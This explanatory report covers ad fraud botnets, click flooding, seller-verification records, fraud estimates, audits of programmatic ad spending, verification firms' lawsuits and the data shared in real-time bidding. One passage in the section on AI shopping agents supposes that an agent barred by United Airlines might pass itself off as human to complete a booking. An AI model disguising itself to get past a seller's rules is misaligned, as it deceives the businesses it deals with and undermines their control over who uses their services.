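BadBox 2.0 produced five billion fake ad requests a week, according to *Explaining botnet* (Rijo, 2026). If these were spread evenly over ten million devices, each device would have sent about three an hour. A television that someone was watching could easily generate as many, so a single infected device need not look odd.

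The BadBox devices lacked Google's certification, but a company that makes certified Android devices has also been linked to ad fraud. In November 2026, Google announced that it had helped take apart a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes made by the company, a Chinese manufacturer called Videostrong. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes "with high confidence" that Videostrong built the backdoor itself and sold access to criminal groups. Some of the groups' software reported views of ads that had never appeared on a screen, and some scrolled and clicked in hidden windows.

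*Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google's tests missed the malicious code because it arrived only after the box first started up. According to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026), the criminal groups also rented out the owners' internet connections to people who wanted to hide their location. Stopping only the ad fraud would therefore have left the groups with another source of income. Google expects that shutting down their control servers will also cut off at least ten million other devices. Google's report does not name any exchange, ad network or advertiser that paid for the fake views, and it includes no reply from Videostrong.

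### Taking credit for app installs

Some advertisers try to avoid paying for worthless views by paying only when somebody installs their app. A measurement company then decides which ad network gets the fee, often by crediting the last click before the install. A network can exploit this by reporting huge numbers of clicks that never happened, a practice called click flooding.

Suppose 10,000 people a week install an app without being prompted by an ad. If a network reports false clicks for a fifth of all phone users, about 2,000 of those people will appear to have clicked on one of its ads first. If the advertiser pays $3 per install, the network earns $6,000 a week for installs it didn't cause. The people and the installs are real, so a search for bots among the new customers would find none.

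Uber has made the best-documented accusations of this kind. Phunware, a mobile advertising company, sued Uber in 2017 over $3.09 million in unpaid work, according to Marketing Dive, and Uber countersued. Uber's law firm, Reed Smith (2021), reports that most of the installs Phunware took credit for came from click flooding, and that Phunware falsified reports to hide that it was running Uber's ads on pornographic sites. In October 2016, one Phunware employee wrote that it was "time to spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on."

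The court never weighed this evidence at trial. Phunware had destroyed both the logs showing where the ads ran and the files of an employee who had investigated the fraud, so the judge dismissed its claim and entered a default judgment for Uber. The two companies then settled, for $6 million according to *10 crucial lessons from the $6m Uber ad fraud settlement*, a blog post by CHEQ, which sells fraud protection.

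Uber also sued five other ad networks, which had received $70 million through its agency, Fetch, between 2015 and 2017. According to AdExchanger's account of the complaint, one network reported 55,430 clicks a day on Uber ads in a flashlight app that had only 54,735 daily users. Two related defendants said they had bought most of their ads through exchanges such as MoPub, but MoPub told Uber it was unaware of any such purchases. These are allegations, and Uber had earlier dropped a similar suit against Fetch. Reuters' *Uber is sued over payment for mobile ads it called fraudulent* (2018) reports that Fetch in turn sued Uber for unpaid bills.

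The most persuasive evidence came when Uber stopped the campaign in March 2017. Total installs did not fall substantially. Installs credited to mobile ads dropped, and installs not credited to any ad rose by almost the same number. The same would happen with the 2,000 installs in the example. This shift alone does not prove fraud, because legitimate ads can also get credit for customers who would have come anyway, as eBay's search ads did.

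While Uber was paying these networks, it had a team monitoring them. Augustine Fou, an independent fraud researcher quoted by AdExchanger, partly blames advertisers who demand more installs than honest networks can supply, because "there aren't enough humans."

### Checking who the seller is

The industry's main answer to false site names is a set of public records. The first, ads.txt, dates from 2017.

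| Record | Who supplies it | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| ads.txt | The website, as a text file at its own address | Which exchange accounts may sell its space, and which of them the site controls itself (marked DIRECT) |
| sellers.json | The exchange | Which business it pays for each account, and whether that business owns the site (marked PUBLISHER) |
| Supply-chain object | Each firm that sells or resells the impression, inside the bid request | Which firms have handled this impression |

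Suppose a bid request offers space on a newspaper's site through account 123 at exchange A. The buyer's software checks whether the newspaper's ads.txt file lists that account. It then looks up the account in the exchange's sellers.json file to see who gets paid, and compares both files with the chain of sellers in the bid request. If Media Methane had tried to sell *New York Times* space this way, its account would have been missing from the newspaper's ads.txt file, and the buyer could have declined to bid. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes buyers running these checks in real time.

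The records work only if publishers fill them in and buyers use them. Muhammad Ahmad Bashir and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than 60% of leading publishers that sold ads in real-time auctions had adopted ads.txt, and that exchanges mostly seemed to respect it. But they observed major exchanges buying ad space from sellers that the publisher had not authorised. 3ve kept running for more than a year after ads.txt came out. These findings suggest that the file made crude impersonation harder, but they don't show how much money it saved.

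*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) compared the records with each other and found many gaps. Some publishers listed account numbers that the exchange had no record of. Some exchanges withheld the names buyers need by marking sellers as confidential, which the sellers.json standard allows. Some intermediaries had no sellers.json file. Misinformation sites had more of the errors that make the checks fail, even after adjusting for site popularity. But a mismatch can be an innocent mistake, so a buyer that rejected every mismatch would also turn away honest publishers.

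Sellers can also evade the checks with entries that look valid. In a practice called pooling, unrelated sites share one seller account. A buyer confirms that the account is authorized to sell ad space on a respectable site, but the same account also collects money for sites the buyer would never knowingly pay. No authority enforces the standards, and *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) points out that ads.txt relies on everyone following the rules.

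Even perfect records would show only who the seller is, not whether the audience is real. A fraudster can set up a site, list it correctly in every file, and use a million infected televisions to generate visits that buyers pay for.

### How much fraud is there?

Proven losses are far smaller than the usual estimates. BuzzFeed News reported in 2018 that fraudsters would steal an estimated $19 billion that year. The $29 million that businesses paid for 3ve's ads over almost three years is about 0.15% of that one-year estimate. The consultancy Juniper Research had also forecast $19 billion for 2018, but in 2019 it put the 2018 total at $35 billion.

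Estimates for the same year can differ just as widely. For 2019, Juniper put the loss at $42 billion, while the ANA and the security firm White Ops put it at $5.8 billion. Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026) gives $25.3 billion for the first half of 2026 alone.

| Estimate | Amount | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|
| ANA and White Ops, 2019 | $5.8 billion | Bots only, scaled up from the ads of about 50 large advertisers |
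| Juniper Research, 2019 | $42 billion | A market model that covers websites, mobile phones and apps |
| Spider Labs, first half of 2026 | $25.3 billion | A fraud rate of 5.58% applied to worldwide spending |

The basis given in the last row is an inference. Dividing $25.3 billion by 5.58% gives about $453 billion, which is close to six months of digital ad spending worldwide. If Spider Labs multiplied that spending by 5.58%, it assumed that fraud is as common on Google Search and Facebook as in the traffic it monitors. Spider Labs also sells fraud detection, so it benefits from a high estimate. However, White Ops sold fraud detection too, and its estimate was the lowest of the three.

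Estimates of a single scheme can differ just as widely. Methbot sold between $3 million and $5 million of ads a day, according to MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term*. At that rate, it would have reached the $7 million that prosecutors attributed to the whole scheme within two and a half days. White Ops reported that 3ve sent out 3 to 12 billion ad requests a day, while prosecutors documented $29 million in losses from just one branch of 3ve. At $2 per thousand, $29 million would pay for 14.5 billion impressions, fewer than 3ve offered in a week. Estimates based on attempted sales will be far higher than those based on payments, because many requests find no buyer and prosecutors count only losses they can document.

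Detection errors add more uncertainty. Suppose a filter flags 6% of traffic as fake. If it catches half of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real visitors, the true share of fakes is 8.3%. If it catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real visitors, the true share is 1.2%. An analyst would need a large sample of traffic known to be real or fake to choose between these answers, but nobody has identified the most successful fakes. Fou's remarks to AdExchanger imply that 99% of the traffic on offer is fake. That figure is hard to believe, but it shows how little the available data limits experts' estimates.

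### When the bot is a customer

Until recently, a software visitor to a website was almost never a potential buyer. AI agents have changed that. They are systems built on language models that plan and act towards a goal. A person can now ask an agent to find running shoes, and the agent will open the shops' pages and may buy the shoes too.

HUMAN Security, formerly White Ops, tracks agents on the websites it protects. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agents sent these sites 2.6 times as many requests in October 2026 as in September, and about eight times as many as in August. Meta's Muse, which launched on September 8, accounted for 59% of October's requests, and OpenAI's products for about 30%. About 85% of requests went to product and search pages, and only 1.9% reached a checkout. Checkout requests roughly doubled in a month, growing more slowly than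 agent traffic as a whole. HUMAN's customers are not a random sample of the web, but the choice of sites alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

The definition of invalid traffic does not fit visits by agents well. Suppose an agent opens 20 pages with three ads each and then buys a $100 pair of shoes. A person with real interest is behind the visit, but no person saw any of the 60 ads. At $2 per thousand, advertisers paid 12 cents for them. A filter that blocks the agent as a bot saves the 12 cents but may cost a shop the $100 sale. It is probably best to let the agent in and not charge for the ads, unless advertisers decide that influencing an agent is worth paying for.

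To do that, a site has to recognise the agent. Resemble AI, which sells a detection tool, reported that six existing bot detectors caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents in its tests, while its own tool caught at least 98.8% (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*). The company did not publish the sample size or how often its tool mistakes people for agents. The missing error rate matters because a tool that flagged every visitor would catch every agent.

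Agents could instead identify themselves. In *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*, Rijo (2026) reports that 300 publishing executives went to Washington in September 2026 to support a bill that would require AI bots to do so. The bill targets software that copies articles, so it may do little about shopping agents. Agents would also need to prove who they are, or fraudsters could claim to be a popular shopping assistant, just as Zhukov claimed to be *The New York Times*.

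Honest agents have their own reason to stay anonymous if sellers turn agents away. United Airlines changed its contract in November 2026 to bar AI agents from buying tickets, according to *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026). An agent that identifies itself to United can't make the booking its customer asked for, but it might succeed if it passes for a human.

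## Why do audits fail to show where the money went?

To trace an advertiser's money, an auditor has to find the same impression in the buyer's records and the seller's records and compare the amounts. If the advertiser paid $5 and the publisher received $3, the fees of the companies in between should add up to $2. Advertisers' trade bodies in Britain and the US have each organised a large study of this kind, with help from some of the biggest companies in the market. Both studies had great difficulty getting the data, and the British one could match only a small part of what it got.

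### The British study

ISBA, which represents British advertisers, hired the accounting firm PwC to find out how much of its members' programmatic spending reached publishers. According to ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020), fifteen advertisers, including Unilever, Tesco and HSBC, paid for the work. Twelve publishers, including *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph*, supplied their revenue records. PwC also used data from the advertisers' agencies, five demand-side platforms and six exchanges. The participants accounted for about £100 million of programmatic spending in a UK market of about £2 billion.

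The study took a year to set up and another to carry out. Problems with data access and formats added nine months to the schedule. Some intermediaries did not know whose permission they needed to release data. PwC sometimes had to ask four companies to approve the release of one data set covering one part of one supply chain.

In the end, PwC had 2.2 billion lines of data and 267 million impressions that the fifteen advertisers had bought from the twelve publishers through nearly 300 chains of companies. It managed to match 31 million of the impressions, or 12%. On average, each £100 spent on those was divided as follows.

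| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agency | £7 |
| Demand-side platform | £8 |
| Other technology for the advertiser, such as verification and data | £10 |
| Unknown | £15 |
| Exchange | £8 |
| Other technology for the publisher | £1 |
| Publisher | £51 |

The £15 is the difference between the winning bid in the buying platform's log and the revenue that the exchange recorded for the same impression. It varied from nothing to 86% of spending, depending on the supply chain. PwC could not determine what caused the difference, but it listed possible causes, including hidden fees, resellers, currency conversion, discounts after the auction and missing data.

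These averages give every supply chain equal weight, however little money passed through it. Suppose one chain carries 10 million impressions and pays publishers 60% of the advertiser's money, while another carries 10,000 and pays 30%. The average is 45%, although nearly all the money went through the first chain. Averaging the twelve publishers' own shares, which ranged from 49% to 67%, gives about 58%. The unknown part was therefore probably not 15% of the total money.

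The averages may also be too favourable, because they cover only the impressions with records good enough to match. Even among those, publishers generally received a smaller share when the data did not identify the type of ad or sale, so their share may well have been smaller on the other 88% of impressions.

### Matching 1,000 impressions by hand

PwC's data included dates written as 1581900137000 and as 11.01.20, which could mean 11 January or 1 November. Some amounts were in pounds and others in dollars, with two to nineteen decimal places.

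The following invented example shows how much trouble this causes. An advertiser buys 1,000 genuine impressions. The demand-side platform and the exchange both log all of them, and a typical impression looks like this:

| | Buyer's log | Seller's log |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | b-7731 | x-20458 (700 rows also contain the buyer's identifier) |
| Time | 1579034669 | 2020-01-14 15:44:29 |
| Page | Always recorded | Missing from 60 rows |
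| Price | "bid": £0.0040 | "gross revenue": $0.0045 |

The auditor first matches the 700 rows that share an identifier. The other 300 impressions went through a reseller that replaced the buyer's identifier with its own, so the auditor has to match them by time and page. The buyer records time as seconds since the start of 1970 in universal time, while the seller uses New York time. The two times in the table are identical after conversion.

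The auditor then looks for rows with the same page and a time within two seconds. This gives a single candidate for 180 impressions. For another 60, several people opened the page at almost the same moment, and the auditor can't tell which row belongs to which impression. The last 60 have no page in the seller's log. In total, 880 impressions match and 120 don't.

For the 880 matches, the buyer's log totals £3.52 and the seller's totals $3.96. The auditor converts the dollars to £3.05 at the quarter's average rate of $1.30 to the pound, and reports that 47p, or 13% of the spending, is missing.

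The 47p gap has two causes, neither of them theft. The exchange used that day's rate of $1.25 to the pound, so its $3.96 was worth £3.17, which explains 12p. The other 35p comes from bid shading. The platform logged its original bid, then a shading service lowered the bid by 10%, and the advertiser paid the lower price.

Now suppose the platform charges the advertiser the full £3.52 and keeps the 35p. Both logs look the same as before. The auditor could find the theft by checking what the advertiser paid for these 880 impressions, but not from an invoice that gives only one total for a month of ads from many sellers.

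The platform could also bill for impressions that it never bought. Counting the rows in a real exchange's log would not expose these fakes, because the log also contains other buyers' impressions. The fakes would look like the 120 impressions that failed to match, which cost 48p. The auditor therefore can't prove that any money was stolen, or rule out the theft of 83p of the £4 spent, about a fifth. To do better, the auditor would need an identifier that every reseller passes on and a record of what the advertiser paid for each impression.

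### What has improved since 2020

PwC's second study for ISBA, published in January 2023, found that the unexplained share of spending had fallen from 15% to 3% and that publishers were receiving more, according to Mi3's *ISBA study finds greater transparency*. Mi3 attributes the improvement in matching to more standardised data, better access to logs and clearer contracts. The Drum (2023) reports that trade bodies had also worked with PwC to make standardised data easier to collect.

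Critics quoted by Mi3 objected that companies still could not match 96% of impressions from end to end. PwC failed to match 88% in 2020, but the two figures probably count different things. PwC's figure covers only ads that the participating advertisers bought from the participating publishers, which were 19% of all the impressions those advertisers bought. PwC had therefore matched only about 2% of everything they bought. If the critics were counting everything, the matched share had roughly doubled to 4%.

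Most of the unexplained share disappeared as the records improved, which is reassuring because we would expect that if bad data were the main cause. But companies chose whether to take part, and The Drum points out that less scrupulous ones were unlikely to volunteer. We can therefore infer little from the 3% about the rest of the market. Sam Tomlinson, who led the work at PwC, thought people paid too much attention to the unexplained money. He argues in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the more important finding is how hard it was to get usable data.

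### The American studies

American advertisers had similar trouble. Sixty-seven companies wanted to take part in the ANA's 2023 study, 44 completed the legal work, and only 21 obtained their data. Three large demand-side platforms, run by The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo, did not participate. Google's DV360 did not actively participate, but the researchers got its logs from advertisers and agencies. AdX and four other exchanges declined or could not supply data in time.

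The ANA study covered $123 million of spending between September 2022 and January 2023. Of every dollar that entered a demand-side platform, 29 cents went to transaction costs, mainly platform and exchange fees. Another 35 cents paid for ads that were fake, not viewable, impossible to measure or on made-for-advertising sites. The ANA concluded that only 36 cents "effectively reaches the consumer".

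More than half of the other 64 cents bought ad space, so intermediaries didn't keep all of it. Some of this space was useful too. An ad that a verification company can't measure may still have had a reader. The 36-cent figure also can't be compared directly with the publishers' £51 in the British study, because that study counts money rather than the quality of the ads and starts before the agency takes its fee.

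Access to data has improved in some ways. By 2024, most suppliers offered log-level data, according to HispanicAd's *2024 Programmatic Benchmark Study*. New additions included Yahoo and TripleLift, which were missing from the 2023 study. Direct contracts have not obviously become more common. In 2023, 52% of participating advertisers had a contractual right to get data directly from their demand-side platform, according to Reed Smith's *Ad Bites 3*. In late 2025, the ANA reported as progress that half of the participants in its benchmark had direct contracts with suppliers.

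Transaction costs have hardly changed. Fiducia, which runs the benchmark with the ANA, put them at 27.2% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 29% in the original study. The benchmark now includes a lot of internet-connected television, so even this small drop may come from the different mix of ads.

Fiducia also reports that invalid traffic accounted for only 0.1% of spending. The ANA's method relies on the verification companies' data to decide which impressions are genuine, so this figure leaves out any bots that those companies mislabel as people.

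### What the verification companies check

DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), two of the best-known verification companies, measure whether an ad had a chance to be seen, whether the visitor was a person, and whether the page was suitable for the brand. HUMAN Security, which tracks AI agents on websites, also looks for bots on behalf of many exchanges and buying platforms.

Verification can happen before or after the auction. In a pre-bid check, the buying platform uses the verification company's data to avoid bidding on suspicious impressions. In a post-bid check, code that loads with the ad reports what happened, and the verification company removes known bots from the impressions the advertiser has to pay for. If DoubleVerify finds malicious bots at this stage, it notifies the advertiser, which can ask the publisher for a refund.

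The Media Rating Council, an industry body, sets standards for this work and accredits companies that meet them. It divides invalid traffic into two kinds. Companies can find general invalid traffic, such as visits from a search engine crawler that identifies itself, through routine checks such as lists of known bots and data centres. Sophisticated invalid traffic, such as that from the infected televisions in recent fraud schemes, takes more advanced analysis to detect.

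### Ads shown to declared bots

In March 2025, Adalytics, a company that sells ad-transparency services, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a study of some of the easiest bots to catch. Adalytics obtained records from three sets of harmless bots that crawl the web for purposes such as research and security. The bots had visited more than two million websites over seven years, and some openly identified themselves. Adalytics examined the code of the ads they received to see which companies were involved.

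Ads from thousands of brands had gone to these bots. Some US Navy ads contained a reference to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service but still went to declared bots in a Google data centre. An IAS tag on publishers' pages labelled 17% of visits by declared bots and 77% of visits by other bots as human. Some publishers never showed ads to one of the declared bots, which suggests that declared bots could be filtered out.

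Several buyers told AdExchanger that some companies spend millions of dollars a year on pre-bid filters meant to keep them from buying ads shown to bots (*The Ad Industry's Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought*).

DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had looked at only half of the process. It argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that bots that get past the pre-bid filter should be removed from the count afterwards, so that the advertiser doesn't pay for them. It also listed technical reasons why a pre-bid filter might not block a known bot, such as the limits of a particular buying platform. The Media Rating Council made a similar point about the industry's reliance on filtering after the ad has run.

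This is a reasonable defence against the charge that advertisers lost money, but it doesn't answer the charge that the pre-bid filters were oversold. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics* reports that one buyer expected the tools to filter out declared bots in real time because of how The Trade Desk's software described them. Other platforms' descriptions did not mention this.

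Adalytics' examples also don't show how often DoubleVerify's filter fails. DoubleVerify advertises that its pre-bid service stops 99% of general invalid traffic. If a billion of these bot impressions came up for sale, that filter would still let ten million through, so Adalytics could find many examples even if the 99% figure were accurate. To check the figure, Adalytics would need to know how many ads the filter had blocked.

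The IAS result is harder to dismiss because it is an error rate. IAS objected that Adalytics had tested its tag for publishers, which is designed to measure traffic without blocking ads, but that tag should still label bots correctly. IAS also said that publishers see the same data it reports to buyers, so a wrong label could affect both. IAS's better objection is that bots from one of the three sources don't always identify themselves, which makes them harder to recognise.

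The 77% figure gives a rough idea of how far off the ANA's 0.1% could be. If verification companies missed 77% of all bots and never mistook a person for one, the true share would be about 0.4%, which is still small. However, the bots behind the 77% figure were not trying to pass as people, and the companies may well miss a larger share of bots that are.

### The lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in Maryland in 2025, alleging that the Adalytics report falsely implied that DoubleVerify's customers regularly pay for ads shown to bots. The company claimed that, after the ads ran, it had caught every impression in the report that it could identify in its records. It also alleged that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots presented as ads from its customers had no apparent connection to the company.

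Adalytics answered that its report never stated or implied that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for those specific ads, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*. But the Adalytics report mentioned log files and invoices suggesting that ad tech companies had billed advertisers for ads served to declared bots.

In April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang allowed most of the case to proceed, including the false advertising and defamation claims. He dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships, but DoubleVerify may revise and refile it. At this stage he had to assume that DoubleVerify's factual allegations were true (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*), so the ruling does not settle whether Adalytics's report was accurate. To win on false advertising, DoubleVerify must prove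 that Adalytics published the report to promote its own services.

According to *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (Tushnet, 2026), the judge found some of the allegations behind the defamation claim sufficient but not "overly compelling". Adalytics's report had warned readers not to assume that a company was at fault because it had handled an ad shown to a bot. The judge held that this warning was not specific enough to protect Adalytics.

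DoubleVerify is also a defendant. Investors filed a class action against it in May 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. In another suit, a shareholder acting on the company's behalf alleges that it overbilled customers for ads shown to declared bots, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*. These suits could reveal billing records that would help settle the argument. In the meantime, anyone thinking of publishing a similar study has to consider the cost of defending it in court.

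### Do advertisers lack the right to see the data?

Missing data rights clearly explain part of the problem. PwC lost months to requests for permission, and 23 of the 67 companies interested in the ANA's study never completed the legal work. Unlike a court-appointed monitor, a trade body can't force a supplier to cooperate. The improvement in Britain after contracts became clearer also supports this explanation.

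Another 23 companies completed the legal work but still failed to take part. ISBA also found that publishers rarely used their right to audit exchanges, and recommended that they do so at least every other year.

Companies can also miss problems in data they already have. Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* reports that the newspaper publisher Gannett sent out bid requests with the wrong page addresses, and that several major exchanges sold ads using those addresses throughout the nine months Adalytics observed. Four verification companies received data about the declared addresses. Comparing those addresses with the pages where the ads appeared would have exposed the mismatch.

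### Do the auditors depend on the companies they audit?

DoubleVerify earned $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026). About 9% came from platforms and publishers that paid it to check their own ad space. The rest came from advertisers, so the simple version of this explanation, that sellers pay for the audit, doesn't fit very well.

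A more serious conflict arises when the same company sells the filter and measures what gets through. DoubleVerify earned $117.6 million from helping advertisers assess impressions before they bought them. If its post-bid check finds many bots, it is also finding fault with its own pre-bid service.

DoubleVerify's fees create another conflict of interest. Most advertisers pay it a fixed amount per thousand impressions, so it earns less if a bad report leads them to buy fewer. FouAnalytics, a competitor, began offering unlimited verification for a flat $2 million a year in August 2026. Under that plan its revenue doesn't depend on how many impressions a client buys, but the price is far too high for most advertisers.

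Outsiders will soon know less about DoubleVerify's income. The audience measurement company Nielsen completed its $2.15 billion purchase of DoubleVerify on 30 November 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition*). Rijo had written earlier that DoubleVerify would stop publishing its accounts after the sale.

Its critics can have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026, BidSwitch, which is paid to route suppliers' ad space to buyers, began offering those suppliers optional Adalytics audits for free (Rijo (2026), in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*).

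These conflicts may make verification less reliable, but they can't explain why PwC matched only 12% of impressions, because the advertisers who paid for that study wanted to know where their money went.

### Do the buyers want to know?

An advertiser's staff and agencies may not want a thorough audit. A marketing manager who has reported low prices and almost no fraud for years gains little from an audit that proves the reports wrong. Agencies whose pay depends on saving the client money have a similar reason to avoid one. Some agencies also buy ad space and resell it to their clients without disclosing what it cost, and a full audit would reveal their profit. The ANA advises advertisers to find out when this is happening.

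The benchmark for the second quarter of 2026 shows that a low price can be misleading. Fiducia divided the advertisers into stronger and weaker performers, then calculated what each group paid per thousand impressions and per thousand impressions that met all the benchmark's quality standards.

| | Weaker performers | Stronger performers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per thousand impressions | $6.55 | $7.90 |
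| Price per thousand good impressions | $13.80 | $11.94 |
| Share of spending on impressions that could not be measured | 22.7% | 10.4% |

A manager judged on price per impression (the first row) would look better in the weaker group, which paid 17% less by that measure but 16% more per good impression. The gap already existed in the first quarter, when the stronger group turned 54.0% of its spending into good impressions and the weaker group 32.1%, according to the ANA.

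Publishers and advertisers often leave their rights and tools unused. Some people may avoid audits to protect a bonus, but this evidence doesn't prove that anyone did, and the expense of audits is a simpler explanation.

ISBA reports that its study cost many times what the fifteen advertisers had paid for it. Together they spent roughly £80 million a year on programmatic ads. If 15% of that was unexplained, that was £12 million, or £800,000 each on average, and an audit would recover only the part that somebody had wrongly kept. That might justify the effort for a company like Unilever, but at the same rate a small shop that spends £10,000 a year on ads could recover £1,500 at most.

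## Who controls the personal data sent out with each auction?

Auditors struggled to get records of advertisers' own purchases, but data about the people who see the ads is shared much more freely. Exchanges send it to every company they invite to bid, and each recipient decides whether to keep it. Laws, contracts and viewers' own choices limit what recipients may do with the data, but don't stop them from saving a copy.

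### What a bid request reveals

Suppose someone reads an article about depression on a phone in a clinic's waiting room. The OpenRTB standard, which the industry body IAB Tech Lab maintains, has fields for all of the following. The reader's details are invented.

| Field | Example | What a recipient could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Page address | An article called "Living with depression" | A possible illness |
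| Search string | "antidepressant side effects" | What led the reader to the page |
| Device location | Coordinates, accurate to 10 metres | Which building the reader is in |
| Home location | A postcode | Roughly where the reader lives |
| IP address | The phone's internet address | The network the phone is using |
| Advertising ID | A code that the phone's operating system supplies | Which other requests came from this phone |
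| Data segments | "Expecting a baby" | What other companies have guessed about the reader |

Some segments come from data brokers, companies that trade in information about people they never deal with directly (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining data broker*).

Most of the fields are optional, and many requests contain far less than this. The standard now discourages using its fields for gender and year of birth. But even a sparse request is useful, because the advertising ID links it to others from the same phone. If one request places a phone in a clinic at noon and others place it in the same house every night, a recipient can work out who visited the clinic without receiving a name.

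Bidders need to see the request before deciding what to offer, so the losers receive the same data as the winner. If an exchange invites 30 platforms to bid, one shows an ad and the other 29 still have the reader's details. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, describes each auction as a broadcast to potentially dozens of bidders. It adds that buyers have pushed publishers to share as much data as possible, because they pay more for impressions they know more about.

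### Counting the broadcasts

The best-known estimate of how often these auctions broadcast personal data comes from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group that has fought real-time bidding in several courts. ICCL's *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022) puts the total at 178 trillion broadcasts a year, 107 trillion about people in the US and 71 trillion about people in Europe. ICCL combined 30 days of industry figures from a confidential source with population statistics, assuming 90% of people are online. The result was 747 broadcasts a day for the average American and 376 for the average European.

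Outsiders can't check the count because the source is confidential. The averages are also rough. The figure of 747 is a simple average of the results for the fifty states and Washington, DC, so Wyoming counts as much as California. Dividing ICCL's 294 billion daily US broadcasts by a population of about 332 million gives nearly 890 per person a day.

ICCL considers its total an underestimate because it excludes Facebook and Amazon. However, the total is a poor measure of how many ads people saw, since a publisher that offers one slot to ten exchanges can set off ten broadcasts for a single ad. It also doesn't measure how many companies received each broadcast. Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive data about Americans, but that is the number of possible recipients. Even if ICCL's count were ten times too high, the average American would still appear in about 75 broadcasts a day.

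"Data breach" is also ICCL's own description. The term usually refers to accidental leaks or theft, but the exchanges send this data out on purpose.

### What happens when a reader says no

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, created the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) to pass readers' choices about their data to the companies in the auction.

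1. A pop-up on the publisher's site asks the reader which companies may use their data and for what purposes. A specialist firm called a consent management platform usually supplies it.
2. The platform turns the answers into the TC String, a line of characters that encodes a series of yes-or-no entries.
3. Code on the page passes the string along, and it goes into the bid request next to the reader's other details.
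4. Each recipient looks up its own number in the string. Google's advertising products, for example, are number 755.
5. The recipient works out what the reader has allowed and is supposed to act accordingly.

By step 4, the recipient already has the data. If the answer is no, one company might delete the request while another stores it. The exchange receives no bid from either, so somebody would have to search the recipients' servers to tell which one kept the data. AdExchanger's *The TCF, IAB Europe's GDPR Workaround, Got Shot Down By Belgium's DPA* similarly reports that other companies could not identify misuse of the string during the auction or afterwards. ICCL's *RTB online ad auctions* cites an industry document's admission that there are "no technical measures" to control the data once it has been sent.

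The string restricts only the companies that choose to read and obey it. OpenRTB's "do not track" and "limit ad tracking" flags have the same weakness, since they are sent in the same message as the data they are meant to protect.

Some companies do obey the consent string. According to Google's *Troubleshooting IAB EU TCF v2.3 implementation*, Google won't act on a request if the string shows that the pop-up never named Google, or if the section with that information is missing. IAB Europe made this section compulsory for strings created from March 2026, because some companies couldn't tell whether readers had been told about them. The change makes the string easier to read but doesn't stop a company from ignoring it.

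### Who answers for the consent signal?

Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is its "controller" and is legally responsible for that use. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. ICCL's Johnny Ryan and other campaigners began filing complaints about real-time bidding in 2018, and some of these complaints led to a case in Belgium, where IAB Europe is based.

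In February 2022, the Belgian Data Protection Authority decided that the TC String was personal data and that IAB Europe was a joint controller, responsible both for the string and for what companies did with readers' data afterwards. The authority fined the association €250,000 and gave it two months to propose an action plan. AdExchanger reports that the authority estimated IAB Europe's fees from consent platforms at a little over $1 million a year, which made the fine substantial for the association, though tiny for the industry as a whole.

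IAB Europe appealed to Belgium's Market Court, which put questions to the EU Court of Justice. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising*, the EU court ruled in March 2024 that the string is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. The court also ruled that IAB Europe was a joint controller for recording readers' preferences, even though it doesn't hold the data. But IAB Europe was not responsible for later uses, such as personalised advertising, unless it had helped decide why and how companies used the data.

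The Market Court followed this ruling in May 2025. It annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the violations and the fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). It refused to hold IAB Europe jointly responsible for data processing that happens entirely within OpenRTB.

ICCL called the judgment a landmark, and IAB Europe (2025) also welcomed it. Townsend Feehan, the association's chief executive, said the "scary thing" had been the prospect of becoming a joint controller for everything (AdExchanger's *The Legality Of RTB In Europe Has Been Settled*). The judgment makes IAB Europe responsible for the string but leaves no single organisation responsible for the whole broadcast. A regulator that wants to know whether recipients obey the string would have to investigate them one by one.

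DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025) points out that the judgment covers only older versions of the framework. In January 2026, the Market Court also annulled the authority's approval of the action plan, according to IAB Europe (2026). The plan was based on the wider responsibility that the court had since rejected, and the authority had not given IAB Europe a proper hearing. The authority must now decide again. Secure Privacy's *Belgian Market Court Voids TCF Action Plan* cautions that the court did not rule on whether the processing itself is lawful.

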